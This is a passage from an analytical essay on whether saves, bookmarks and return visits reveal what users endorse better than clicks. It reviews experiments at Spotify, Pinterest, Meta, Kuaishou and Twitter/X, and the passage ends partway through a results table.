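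Spotify has since run its own live test. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of calibrating the mix of music and podcasts on the app's home page. For the control group, the target mix was based on each user's past 90 days. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the mix using information such as the time of day, the user's device and past listening. The neural network made podcast recommendations 36.6% more likely to lead to a stream and raised total minutes streamed by 1.28%. Spotify has used the system since March 2025.

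The network learned from a reward of 1 if the user played something from the recommended shelves and 0 if not, so this version of calibration aims for the mix that people are most likely to play from at that moment. It brought podcasts to users whose histories were mostly music, but it gave no special weight to what those users planned to listen to. Feijer and colleagues describe the reward as short-term engagement and intend to add longer-term satisfaction.

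According to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, another common remedy is to model plays and subscriptions jointly. A summary on daily.dev describes a Spotify model for promoting podcasts that predicts streams, clicks, likes and follows together. It reports that the model raised total streams by about 18% in live tests. Someone still has to decide how much a follow is worth compared with a stream, and they can't determine that from a test that counts streams.

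### Asking students what they want to hear

Yang and colleagues instead asked people what they wanted to hear before they had subscribed to anything. They recruited 105 undergraduates in New York City and met each one on a half-hour video call. The students picked one to eight topics from iTunes' podcast categories and could add subtopics that they "aspire to listen to". They then subscribed to up to ten shows from a ranked list.

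The researchers randomly varied two things, creating four groups of 25 to 29 students. On the call, some students saw shows ranked by popularity on iTunes, and the others saw shows ranked by how well they matched the student's chosen topics. A show scored one point for each of its topics that the student had chosen, plus another if its main topic was among them. Both lists drew on the same 2,231 shows.

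The students then used a customised podcast app for four weeks. For some, the home feed contained only new episodes from shows they subscribed to. For the others, it also included episodes from five other shows, which a collaborative filter picked based on the students' subscriptions.

To measure how well a show matched a student's intentions, Yang and colleagues used this ratio:

alignment = |S ∩ A| / |S|

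S is the set of topics iTunes lists for the show, and A is the set of topics the student chose. If iTunes lists a show under "Science & Medicine", "Natural Sciences" and "Comedy", and the student chose only the first two, the show's alignment is 2/3. For subscriptions, the researchers averaged alignment over all the shows a student followed. For listening, they weighted each show by the time spent on it. Suppose the student also follows a second show, with an alignment of 0. The average for her subscriptions is then 1/3. If she listens to the first show for one hour and the second for three, the weighted average for her listening is 1/6.

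Among students who saw shows matched to their topics, alignment was 72.1% higher for subscriptions made on the call, 36.5% higher for subscriptions made during the four weeks, and 24.9% higher for listening time. These are relative gains, so a 24.9% gain would take a student from 50% aligned to about 62%. Changing the home feed had no detectable effect on alignment, though adding unfamiliar shows more than doubled the share of time students spent on shows they hadn't subscribed to.

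The gain in listening is the most interesting of the three because changing a list that students saw only once still affected what they played over the following month. By that measure, students followed through on at least some of the plans they made on the call.

### Would any list have worked?

The 72.1% gain comes partly from the study's design. The researchers ranked shows by how many of a student's topics they covered, then measured success with nearly the same count. People tend to choose from the top of a list, so we would expect subscriptions to match students' topics more closely even if the students barely cared about those topics.

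The listening gain is less circular, but convenience might explain it as well as intention does. The app came loaded with the shows students had subscribed to on the call, and new episodes kept appearing in their feeds. A useful control would have ranked the shows by random topics. If students had listened just as much to shows on those topics, the gain would have had more to do with the order of the list and little to do with their aspirations.

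Popularity is also a weak comparison because it ignores the individual. Almost any information about a student, including their past plays, might have matched their chosen topics better. A comparison with recommendations based on past plays would have been much closer to the choice a streaming service faces. The popular list was not junk either, since the most common choices from it included *TED Talks Daily* and *Hidden Brain*, which plenty of people would be happy to say they listen to.

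Stated topics also differ from saves. A student can tick "Science & Medicine" without having a particular show in mind, whereas someone who saves a documentary has at least seen its title. The students named their topics on a video call with a researcher, which may have encouraged respectable answers. The questions also mixed two kinds of preference, since the main question asked for topics similar to what students "want to listen to" and only the optional question asked what they aspired to hear.

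Total listening time averaged about four and a half hours over the four weeks and did not differ detectably between the groups. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that a service that tracked only total listening would have missed the change in what people listened to. But the study can't rule out that matching shows to intentions reduces engagement, because the groups were small enough that a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. Students could also earn a $20 bonus for using the app at least five days a week, and the researchers sent weekly reminders, both of which would tend to even out how much people listened.

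Of the 99 students who finished, 89 rated their satisfaction with the app, the experiment, their subscriptions and the home feed. Neither recommender had a significant effect by itself. Adding unfamiliar shows to the feed raised satisfaction among students who had started with shows matched to their topics, and lowered it among those who had started with popular shows.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the collaborative filter was building on real interests in one case and on popularity in the other. They also suggest that students may have trusted the recommendations more when they could see a link to topics they had chosen. Either could be right, but students who started with popular shows and saw only their own subscriptions were also quite satisfied, even though their listening was less aligned with what they had said they wanted.

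The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin. The satisfaction result and the listening gain were statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and the researchers tested many outcomes. They surveyed students just after the four weeks ended. No one in this study or the 2022 experiment was asked months later whether they were glad of what they had heard, which is the most important thing to know when interpreting a subscription to a language course.

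### Shows people stick with

In later work at Spotify, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) found that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they are most likely to keep listening to. A recommender trained on first plays will therefore favour shows that are good at attracting a first listen.

The system estimates how likely someone is to play a show now, how playing it would change her history with the show, and how much more she would listen to it later as a result. In an invented example, 10% of people try one show and one in twenty of them keeps listening, while 4% try another and half of them keep listening. Recommending the first show to 1,000 people would produce five regular listeners, compared with twenty for the second.

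In one live test, the system raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), which also uses Spotify data, reports that podcasts differ widely in how well they retain listeners, even within the same category, so calibrating by category would miss those differences.

Subscriptions may be a useful signal simply because they help predict a habit, in which case a service that can observe the habit directly has less need of them. The 81% gain came from predicting repeated consumption and didn't depend on any theory of aspirations. Maystre and colleagues treat recurring listening as a route to long-term satisfaction, but a habit doesn't prove that the listener endorses it. Someone may listen to the same angry talk show every morning and wish she didn't.

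Spotify appears to be moving further towards this kind of measure. According to Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026), the company says it will prioritise return visits as well as time spent. Suppose a woman opens the app every day for the comedies but has never played the Vietnamese course she subscribed to last spring, though she still wants to. Leaving the course unplayed would not lower either number.

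## How do platforms use saves in ranking, and with what results?

A platform that records saves still has to decide how much each one is worth next to a click or a play. Large platforms usually settle this in a *ranking score*, the weighted sum of predicted actions that puts a feed in order:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives it.

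### The weight on a save

In the earlier example, the Mekong documentary overtook a cooking clip when a save counted twice as much as a click. The woman had a 20% chance of saving the documentary, which is high, since people usually save far less often than they click. Suppose her chance is 2% instead, and the other invented numbers stay the same.

| Item | Chance of a click | Chance of a save | Score if a save counts 10 times as much as a click | Score if it counts 40 times as much |
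|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking clip | 40% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Documentary | 5% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The documentary ranks above the clip when a save counts more than 35 times as much as a click, which is the clip's lead in clicks (0.35) divided by the documentary's lead in saves (0.01). With the more generous 20%, the threshold drops to about 1.8 times.

A rare action therefore needs a large weight to have any influence, so a company may give saves a large weight only because people seldom save. Large weights also magnify prediction errors. At a weight of 40, overestimating the chance of a save by one percentage point adds 0.40 to the clip's score, as much as its predicted clicks add.

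### Plays at Netflix, saves at Pinterest

Netflix once relied heavily on members' star ratings, but came to trust what they played more. In 2013, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Xavier Amatriain, who then worked on its recommendations, told *Wired* that many members claimed to watch many foreign films and documentaries but seldom did. In 2017, Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs up or down. Todd Yellin, then a vice-president there, explained that members' behaviour had become a more important signal than their ratings.

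On this view, the woman's save looks like one more flattering statement about her own taste. That is sensible if the aim is to predict what she will play tonight. But an accurate prediction can't show whether she is glad she played it. Neil Hunt had this worry about Netflix's own key measure.

Pinterest, where people collect images called pins on themed boards, publicly takes nearly the opposite position. According to Pinterest's *A more positive internet?* (2023), ranking by viewing time means that people who look at one car crash are shown more car crashes, so the company prioritizes deliberate acts such as saving. It says this replaces gross-out videos and conspiracy theories with step-by-step guides, self-care ideas and inspirational quotes.

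Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, calls this "conscious choice versus unconscious choice". In an interview in *The decision that tanked Pinterest's stock* (Marioni, 2025), he points out that drivers slow down to look at an accident, but most would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another.

In *Pinterest CEO*, Ready (2024) says that soon after he joined, the company found that its recent move into short videos and automated feed optimisation had brought up much of the same "triggering content" as on other platforms. Pinterest retrained its system to favour inspiring content, and by his account the recommendations became much more positive.

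Ready's evidence is mostly commercial. Pinterest's revenue had risen by 11% in the latest reported earnings, and its number of Gen Z users grew by 20% between 2022 and 2023. But Pinterest made other changes in the same period. In 2023, for example, it made the accounts of under-16s private, and Ready credits that decision too with winning over young users. Company-wide growth figures therefore don't show how much of the growth came from ranking.

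Pinterest also cites a study with the Greater Good Science Center at UC Berkeley, which found that ten minutes a day of active engagement with inspiring content protected young people against rising burnout and stress. This finding supports showing people inspiring content, but the study didn't test whether ranking on saves is a good way to find it.

A few months after the retraining, journalists found that grown men were following young girls on Pinterest and sorting innocuous content into sex-themed boards, and that the recommender had offered the men more of it. Ready openly acknowledges this failure. Sorting pins into a board is among the most deliberate things people do online, so a system that rewards deliberate acts will also reward harmful ones unless something else stops it.

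Netflix had lost faith in ratings, while Pinterest had lost faith in viewing time. A rating is a judgment of a film the member has usually seen, while a save is closer to a plan. Even if both companies' complaints were right, it would still be unclear how much weight to give a save.

### Adding return visits to the score

In 2025, Pinterest's engineers tried a more demanding signal, whether people come back to what they save. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which ranks Related Pins, the grid of suggestions beneath a pin someone has just opened. Related Pins handles about half of Pinterest's traffic.

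Pinterest's existing model predicted four actions: tapping a pin to enlarge it, saving it, clicking through to its source website, and staying on that website for more than 35 seconds. So even at Pinterest, the ranking score combined saves with three consumption signals.

To measure whether users returned to the pins they saved, the engineers matched each save on Related Pins with what the same user did on their own profile over the following week. They counted a return visit when the user tapped the saved pin to open it, and also when the user only scrolled past it while looking at a board.

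Within a week of saving, users tapped saved pins about 9 times for every 100 saves, mostly in the first three days. On the ninth day after saving, only 0.3% of saved pins got a tap.

The engineers preferred taps because scrolling past a pin can be accidental, but taps were too rare to give the model many examples. So they counted a save as revisited if the user tapped the pin within the week or scrolled past it on the day of the save.

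This makes the signal weaker than it sounds. Same-day scroll views equaled 25.8% of the number of saves. Even if every tapped pin was also scrolled past that day, about two thirds of the "revisited" saves would involve no tap, unless many of the scroll views were repeat views of the same pins. Someone who saves a picture of a kitchen, then glances over her kitchens board to see how it looks there, counts as having followed through.

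The model then learned a fifth prediction, the probability that a user will both save and revisit a pin. Its weight was 1.27 times the weight on a save. The engineers tested different weights on recorded data and chose the one that most improved the top three recommendations without making the other predictions worse.

The new term adds to the existing credit for a save. Write s for the probability of a save, r for the probability of a revisit once the pin is saved, and u for the weight on a save. The two terms together come to:

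us + 1.27usr = us(1 + 1.27r)

A save that the user will certainly never revisit counts exactly as much as before, and one that she will certainly revisit counts 2.27 times as much. That is enough to change the order of two pins, as in this invented example with u set at 100:

| Pin | Chance of a save | Chance of a revisit if saved | Old credit for saving | New credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for building a shelf | 10% | 10% | 10.0 | 11.3 |
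| Photo of a hairstyle | 8% | 50% | 8.0 | 13.1 |

Neither pin loses credit, but the shelf loses its place, and a feed has only so many places near the top.

### The two-month test

Pinterest tested the new model on live users from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million people in each group. These are the changes relative to the group that kept the old model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
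| Saves per user | +0.94% |
| Taps on saved pins the same day, per user | +0.95% |
| Taps on saved pins within a week, per user | +1.18% |
| Time on the user's own profile | +0.68% |
| Total time on Pinterest | +0.39% |
| Active users | +0.10% |

Pinterest cared most about the last figure, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. It amounts to about one more active user per thousand. Related Pins serves more than 500 million people, so this small gain could mean several hundred thousand more active users if the effect held for all of them. Pinterest has since adopted the system.

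Jiang and colleagues point out that return visits grew faster than saves, so people followed through on a larger share of what they saved, but the difference is tiny. If people would have tapped on 900 of every 10,000 saves under the old model, these figures imply they would tap on 902 under the new one. Most of the extra return visits came from extra saving. The change looks somewhat larger when counting people. The number who tapped on at least one saved pin within a week rose by 1.42%, while the number who saved anything rose by 0.64%.

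It is also unclear how much return visits contributed to the rise in active users. Pinterest tested the new prediction together with extra information given to the model, including how often people had revisited each pin. The new term also raised the overall weight on saves, because it never reduces the credit for a save. A third test group whose feed simply gave saves more weight would have shown whether accounting for return visits added anything. That simpler change might well have failed, since Pinterest had presumably already tuned the old weight, but the published results don't rule out that it would have worked.

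The analysis that inspired the system has a similar problem. People who soon returned to a saved pin were more active over the following month, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that active people may just return sooner. Very active users also save more, so they supply a disproportionate share of the examples from which the model learns what is worth revisiting.

The live test avoids the first of these problems because Pinterest compared two groups of users, rather than comparing keen users with casual ones. The test is decent evidence that this package of changes improved retention. It did not measure whether people were pleased with what they had saved, or even whether they had made a recipe they saved. Jiang and colleagues say only that a return visit "arguably indicates user satisfaction".

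### Does follow-through correct aspirations or discard them?

People often saved pins about DIY and crafts, parenting and health, but revisited them relatively little. They saved fewer pins about beauty, architecture, travel and art, but returned to them more. The new model favoured pins that people tend to revisit, so saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell for finance, health and quotes.

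One can see this as a correction. If someone has saved forty guides to a better bedtime routine and opened none of them, a forty-first is unlikely to help her, and it takes the place of something useful. Saving takes almost no effort, so people can keep doing it long after they have lost any serious intention of acting. Return visits would then distinguish the plans people still intend to act on from those they have given up.

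But present bias predicts the same pattern for plans that people sincerely endorse. Finance and health are textbook cases, since both require effort now for benefits later. If Quickflix had favored films that customers returned quickly, it would have recommended slightly fewer of the "should" films that customers had chosen in advance. Checking saves against what people do in the next few days can bring back the bias that saves were supposed to avoid.

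Pinterest's results raise doubts about its own account of its feed. The company said that self-care ideas and inspirational quotes were among the content that rose to the top when it favoured saves. Two years later, when it began rewarding return visits, health and quotes were among the topics that lost saves. If people weren't using those pins, as the company might argue, their earlier success is poor evidence that ranking on saves helps people improve their lives.

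Return visits also measure whether people look at saved content better than whether they act on it. Someone who saves a photo of a hairstyle or a beautiful house will probably use it by looking at it again. Someone who saves a shelf plan uses it by building the shelf, perhaps after reading the plan carefully once. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that DIY, parenting and health require more practice in real life. A parent who remembers a pin's advice and never needs to open it again counts as having failed to follow through.

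The seven-day limit is another problem, because the model doesn't count later taps. Of the health pin taps made within the week, 18.4% came on days 3 to 6, compared with 15.7% for art. People seem to return to health pins a little later, and some will return after the week is over. This explanation doesn't fit finance, where only 10.6% of taps within the week came on days 3 to 6, the lowest share of any topic. People who saved finance pins mostly either went back quickly or didn't go back within the week.

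Pinterest could give follow-through a smaller role by letting saves determine how much of the feed goes to health or home repairs, and using return visits only to choose among the pins within each topic. A health guide would then compete with other health guides instead of with hairstyles. This would filter out pins that nobody opens without assuming that people who put off a topic have stopped caring about it. However, people who really have stopped caring would keep seeing the topic.

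### Bookmarks and retention

Other companies appear to share Pinterest's belief that users who save things tend to come back, though most of their evidence is private. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up in 2024, participants discussed which actions a platform should weight most to maximise retention. A common theme was that active behaviour, such as bookmarking, deserves more weight than passive behaviour.

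The only public evidence the paper cites for this is YouTube's 2012 switch from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. The case shows that a platform can gain by optimising for more than clicks, but watch time measures consumption, so the case is not direct evidence about bookmarks. The Pinterest test is more relevant, but two of the workshop paper's authors worked at Pinterest, so the test and the workshop's opinion may draw on some of the same experience.

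Even platforms themselves have difficulty finding the right weight for saves. Cunningham and colleagues explain that testing each combination of weights takes a large, long experiment, so a platform can try only a few. It can instead search its existing records for behaviour that correlates with retention, but people who bookmark a lot may differ from other users in ways the records don't capture, and might keep coming back whatever the feed showed them.

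Results can also change direction over time. When Facebook removed some of its quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and begun to rise within three months. Pinterest's two-month experiment was fairly long, since platforms typically test a change for a week or two before launching it, but it would have been too short to catch Facebook's reversal.

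Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of people's active choice to use a platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention is fairly close to endorsement, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. But retention also counts people who open an app out of habit or in response to a notification.

### Where large platforms count saves now

Instagram has used saves in its ranking score. In February 2022, Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* listed saving a post among the actions Instagram predicted, along with commenting, liking and tapping on a profile photo. Meta's newer *Instagram Feed AI system* describes "some of the significant predictions", such as whether someone will swipe through a whole carousel of pictures. Because that list is partial, it doesn't show how much weight a save carries today.

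Meta says that more than 100 models contribute to ranking Facebook's main feed, and it lists the predictions it uses most often for posts from friends, groups and pages. These include how likely someone is to share a post, comment on it, watch its video or find it "worth your time". Facebook lets people save posts, but saving isn't on the list. Following a page and replying to an event invitation, which are similar to saving, are on the list, but not in the group of predictions that Facebook uses most.

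TikTok's best-known ranking formula comes from a leaked internal document that the *New York Times* described in 2021. The formula had terms for likes, comments, plays and playing time, but none for adding a video to favourites. It is too old and simplified to show what TikTok does now.

X has published the most. Bookmarking was not on PPC Land's list of predicted actions from the January 2026 release, and researchers told Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the code was of little use for understanding how the platform works. In August, X added the weights themselves. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports these values:

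| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying a post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |

The longer table in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, does not include bookmarks. But it covers only twenty actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the same code, counts about sixty predictions, so bookmarking could be among the others. Social Media Today relayed one user's conclusion, from reading an X code release, that bookmarks boost a post's reach.

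Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like on X. But according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X sets its weights partly by how rare each action is, and multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that the user will take that action, not by the number of people who already have. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, each adds 0.02 to the score. The weights also change, and Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, puts the weight on a like at 0.708 by December.

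X gives a fairly large weight to one aspirational signal, following an author. It may also be rewarding saves without labelling them as such. Its largest positive weight is for copying a link, which most commentators treat as private sharing, but some people paste links into a notes app or send them to themselves to read later.

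## Is a save better evidence than a click of what someone endorses?

Platforms mostly decide how much weight to give a save by testing what brings people back, which doesn't settle whether saves show what people endorse. Bayes' rule makes that question precise. It starts with how likely a claim was before the evidence, then updates that probability by comparing how often the evidence appears when the claim is true and when it is false.

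Suppose a service shows the woman 1,000 items, and on reflection she would endorse 400 of them. She clicks on 50% of the items she endorses and 40% of the others. She saves 5% of the items she endorses and 1% of the others. These invented rates give the following counts:

| | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Total | Share endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 200 | 240 | 440 | 45% |
| Not clicked | 200 | 360 | 560 | 36% |
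| Saved | 20 | 6 | 26 | 77% |
| Not saved | 380 | 594 | 974 | 39% |

A click raises the probability that she endorses an item from 40% to 45%, while a save raises it to 77%. But she saves only 2.6% of items, and 380 of the 400 items she endorses are not on her list. A missing save lowers the probability that she endorses an item by just one percentage point.

The strength of each signal depends on the ratio between its two rates, which is 5 for a save and 1.25 for a click. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. The starting odds here are 2 to 3, so a save makes them 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. In a worse feed, where she endorsed only 10% of what she saw, a save would raise the probability to only 36%, and she wouldn't endorse most of what she saved.

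The ratio for saves is also fragile, because she saves so few of the items she doesn't endorse that a small change in that rate changes the ratio a lot. If she saved 4% of them instead of 1%, a save and a click would be equally strong evidence.

A single click is weak evidence, but a service collects many clicks, and together they can be strong evidence if they are independent. If each click on a certain kind of clip independently multiplied the odds that a viewer endorses it by 1.25, seven clicks would be nearly as strong evidence as one save, and ninety plays of cooking disasters would make it practically certain that she endorses them. But the plays shouldn't be treated as independent, because one tired evening with autoplay on could have produced all ninety.

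### Estimating the rates

To find the real rates, researchers could ask people whether they endorse each item in a random sample, then count the clicks and saves on the items they endorse and on those they don't. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items, and researchers have asked Twitter users similar questions about the tweets in their timelines. Random sampling matters because a small fraction of users often produces most of the clicks and other actions, so their habits can outweigh everyone else's.

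Few people answer, though. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and that viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. If people save 2.6% of what they see, two or three of those answers will be about something they saved. A service could collect more by asking about saved items more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

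Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The question is about the experience of watching, so someone who has saved a film but not started it can't answer it. A viewer might also be satisfied with a clip at midnight and wish the next morning that she had gone to bed.

Li and his co-authors checked the questionnaire against behaviour. Viewers who said they were satisfied had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers had engaged less. This agreement is some reason to trust the questionnaire, but the cases where answers and behaviour disagree would be more informative for comparing saves with clicks.

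Those cases seem to be common. One platform told the workshop that its models for predicting survey answers typically reached a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained roughly 4% of the variation. Such models use behaviour as well as facts about the user and the item. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects than others, so a single pair of rates for all clicks or all saves would be too crude.

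Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few available answers about satisfaction to check a whole service rather than individual items. If changes that increase engagement tend to lower people's reported satisfaction, the content is more like junk food, and the platform should rely less on engagement. If engagement and satisfaction rise together, the content is more like salad, and the platform can use its behavioural data more fully.

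The rates also depend on why someone opened the app. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023) point out that a viewer who abandons a film after a few minutes may have been choosing something for the family to watch that evening. They describe a study by Mehrotra and others of a music streaming service, in which models predicted satisfaction more accurately when given what users said they had come to do.

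### Calibrating behaviour against an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) estimate how strongly each behaviour indicates value to the user, without surveying anyone. They choose one behaviour that they trust to reflect what users value, called an *anchor*, and calibrate the others against it. Their anchor is pressing the "See less often" button on Twitter's notifications about recommended tweets. They assume that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

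A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and people press the button on 2% of the unwanted ones and on none of the others. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications whose tweets they retweet, then about a tenth of those notifications were unwanted, because 0.2 is a tenth of 2. A retweet therefore implies a 90% chance that the user valued the tweet, compared with 50% for notifications overall.

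The same arithmetic fails for clicks, because people often have to click on something before they know they dislike it. If they press the button on 3% of the notifications they click, the calculation implies that 150% of those notifications were unwanted. Something similar happened in the simplest model Milli and colleagues tried, which gave a clicked notification a −1.19 probability of being valuable.

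Their full method avoids the problem by modelling what users do before they press the button:

1. They draw a network showing which behaviours depend on which. Whether a user values a tweet affects everything except whether she sees the notification in the app's notifications tab. Clicking or opening it comes before retweeting or replying, and makes pressing the button more likely.
2. They set the starting probability that a user values a notification at 50%.
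3. They compare notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that its algorithm chose. They assume that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, which lets them estimate how often people click on each kind.
4. They combine these estimates with the anchor to work out how often people press the button on unwanted notifications, with separate figures for those they have clicked, opened or only seen.
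5. They use those figures to work back from each remaining behaviour to the probability that the user valued the tweet.

Fitted to three days of data from millions of users, the model gave these probabilities:

| Behaviour | Probability that the user valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Turning off notifications | 0% |
| Clicking in the notifications tab | 65% |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | 69% |
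| Spending a long time in the app afterwards | 72% |
| Watching a video in the tweet | 77% |
| Staying on the tweet for over 6 seconds | 80% |
| Clicking a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |
| Staying for over 12 seconds | 95% |
| Favouriting | 95% |
| Retweeting | 96% |
| Staying for over 20 seconds | 99% |
| Quoting the tweet | 100% |

Milli and colleagues did not include bookmarks among the behaviours they studied. They mention bookmarking only when they warn against using favourites as the anchor, because people sometimes favourite a tweet just to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

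The results partly support the idea that deliberate actions are better evidence. Given even starting odds, a user who clicked on a tweet was about 1.9 times as likely to have valued it as not, compared with about 22 times for a user who retweeted it. But staying on a tweet for more than 20 seconds, which is a consumption signal, ranked above retweeting, favouriting and replying. A service that ignored consumption signals because clicks are weak would lose one of the strongest signals in the table.

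The figures also depend on context. Spending a long time in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from her home screen, but only 64% if she had clicked on it in the notifications tab. In the second case she was already using the app, so the notification may have had little to do with how long she stayed.

"Value" in this model means little more than that the user wouldn't ask to see less of something. Someone who spends a minute on an infuriating argument and regrets it may never think to make that request. The perfect score for quoting is also suspicious, because people sometimes quote tweets to mock them. The assumption that nobody valued any of the random notifications is very strong, and the paper itself describes its method for step 3 as a heuristic for rough estimates.

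Milli and colleagues judged the model mainly by whether its ranking of behaviours looked reasonable. They suggest comparing its results with what users say they value, which would be a more independent test. A designer could add bookmarks to the network and estimate their value the same way as for retweets. Using bookmarks as the anchor would not test whether people value what they save, because it would assume this from the start.

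### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) infer what users value from when they return to an app. They assume that both an impulsive system 1 and a thoughtful system 2 can bring a user back. A session of moreish content makes another visit more likely for a short while, whereas a useful session has a weaker effect at first that fades more slowly.

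Their formula for how often a user opens the app at a given moment is:

visit rate = μ + sum over past sessions of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

Here μ is the rate at which she would open the app anyway, and t is the time since a given session. The session's moreishness for her sets a₁, and its usefulness sets a₂. These two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and β₁ is the faster rate.

In their simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was usually 1. Suppose that time is in days, that an evening of clips has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, and that an evening with the Mekong documentary has the reverse. Each evening then adds this much to the woman's visit rate:

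| Time since the session | Clips | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The clips give her a stronger urge to reopen the app straight away, but by the next evening the documentary has about twice the effect. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a statistical model with enough data can separate the two effects using only the times of her visits and what the app showed her. The two effects must fade at different speeds, and she must have seen a wide enough variety of items.

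In tests on simulated users, recommendations based on estimated usefulness did as well as possible, while recommendations based on engagement lost almost half of that value once the two kinds of taste conflicted even slightly. But the simulated visits came from the same formula that was then fitted to them. The test therefore shows that the estimation works if people behave this way, and nobody has yet checked on a real service whether they do.

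The method also needs a lot of data. One set of simulations used about a million sessions to learn a single user's tastes. Someone who opened an app twenty times a day would take about 140 years to reach that number, so a real service would have to pool data across users or accept much rougher estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive use, in which someone may keep returning whatever her visits are like. Their model also averages the items in each session, so it is hard to tell whether she came back for the documentary or for something she watched after it. Jiang and colleagues at least linked each return visit to a particular saved pin.

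The paper suggests combining visit times with other signals, and saves would be an obvious candidate. If sessions with a save led to the slow-fading kind of return more often than sessions with only clicks, that would support using saves as evidence without relying on self-reports, though only as evidence of usefulness as the model defines it.

### Asking people whether they will come back

A simpler approach is to ask people directly. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey question that Meta showed people immediately after recommending a video. It asked how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The question appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and received 63,708 answers across 18 countries.

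Meta also asked separate samples whether the video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests. The researchers then tested which answers helped a model predict whether someone would watch videos again the next day, when the model already had detailed information about that person's behaviour.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
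|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

A survey reaches only a few people, so Meta trained a second model to predict how everyone else would answer. Meta moved videos up the feed when the model predicted a positive answer with high confidence, and down when it predicted a negative one. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, likes rose by 0.17%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The fall in "not interested" feedback is more encouraging than the other results because it suggests that the system wasn't just finding more compulsive videos.

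Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish any longer-run value to users. The question also can't separate endorsement from habit.

Of the three questions, the one about time well spent is closest to asking what people endorse, and it added nothing to the prediction. The behavioural data may already have contained any information those answers could add. But we would also expect this result if coming back the next day has little to do with being glad of the last visit. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues propose, the effect of impulse may last longer than a day.

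### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether aspirational signals help people. They compared recommendations aimed at what people actually wanted to read with ones aimed at what they would ideally want to read.

The researchers first needed models that could predict both. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. For each one, they used two sliders to show how likely they were to read it now and to save it to a reading list. They also gave the article an actual and an ideal score out of 100.

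The researchers picked ten of the articles as possible recommendations, based on how far people's actual and ideal scores for them differed. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict a person's actual score and another to predict the ideal score. Both models used the same 84 inputs, the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings for each of the other 42 articles.

The predictions were useful but rough, off by about 25 points on average. The article a model ranked first out of ten was among the person's top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing.

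In the main study, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts with the two sliders, but gave no actual or ideal scores. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be recommended the article that the actual models ranked highest, the one that the ideal models ranked highest, or one drawn at random from the ten. Participants chose between the recommended article and a random one, but everyone then had to read the recommended article, so the ratings afterwards didn't come only from people who had chosen it.

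Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. To compare the two personalised kinds, the researchers looked only at the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models had picked different articles. The figures below are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Measure | Based on actual preferences | Based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
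| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
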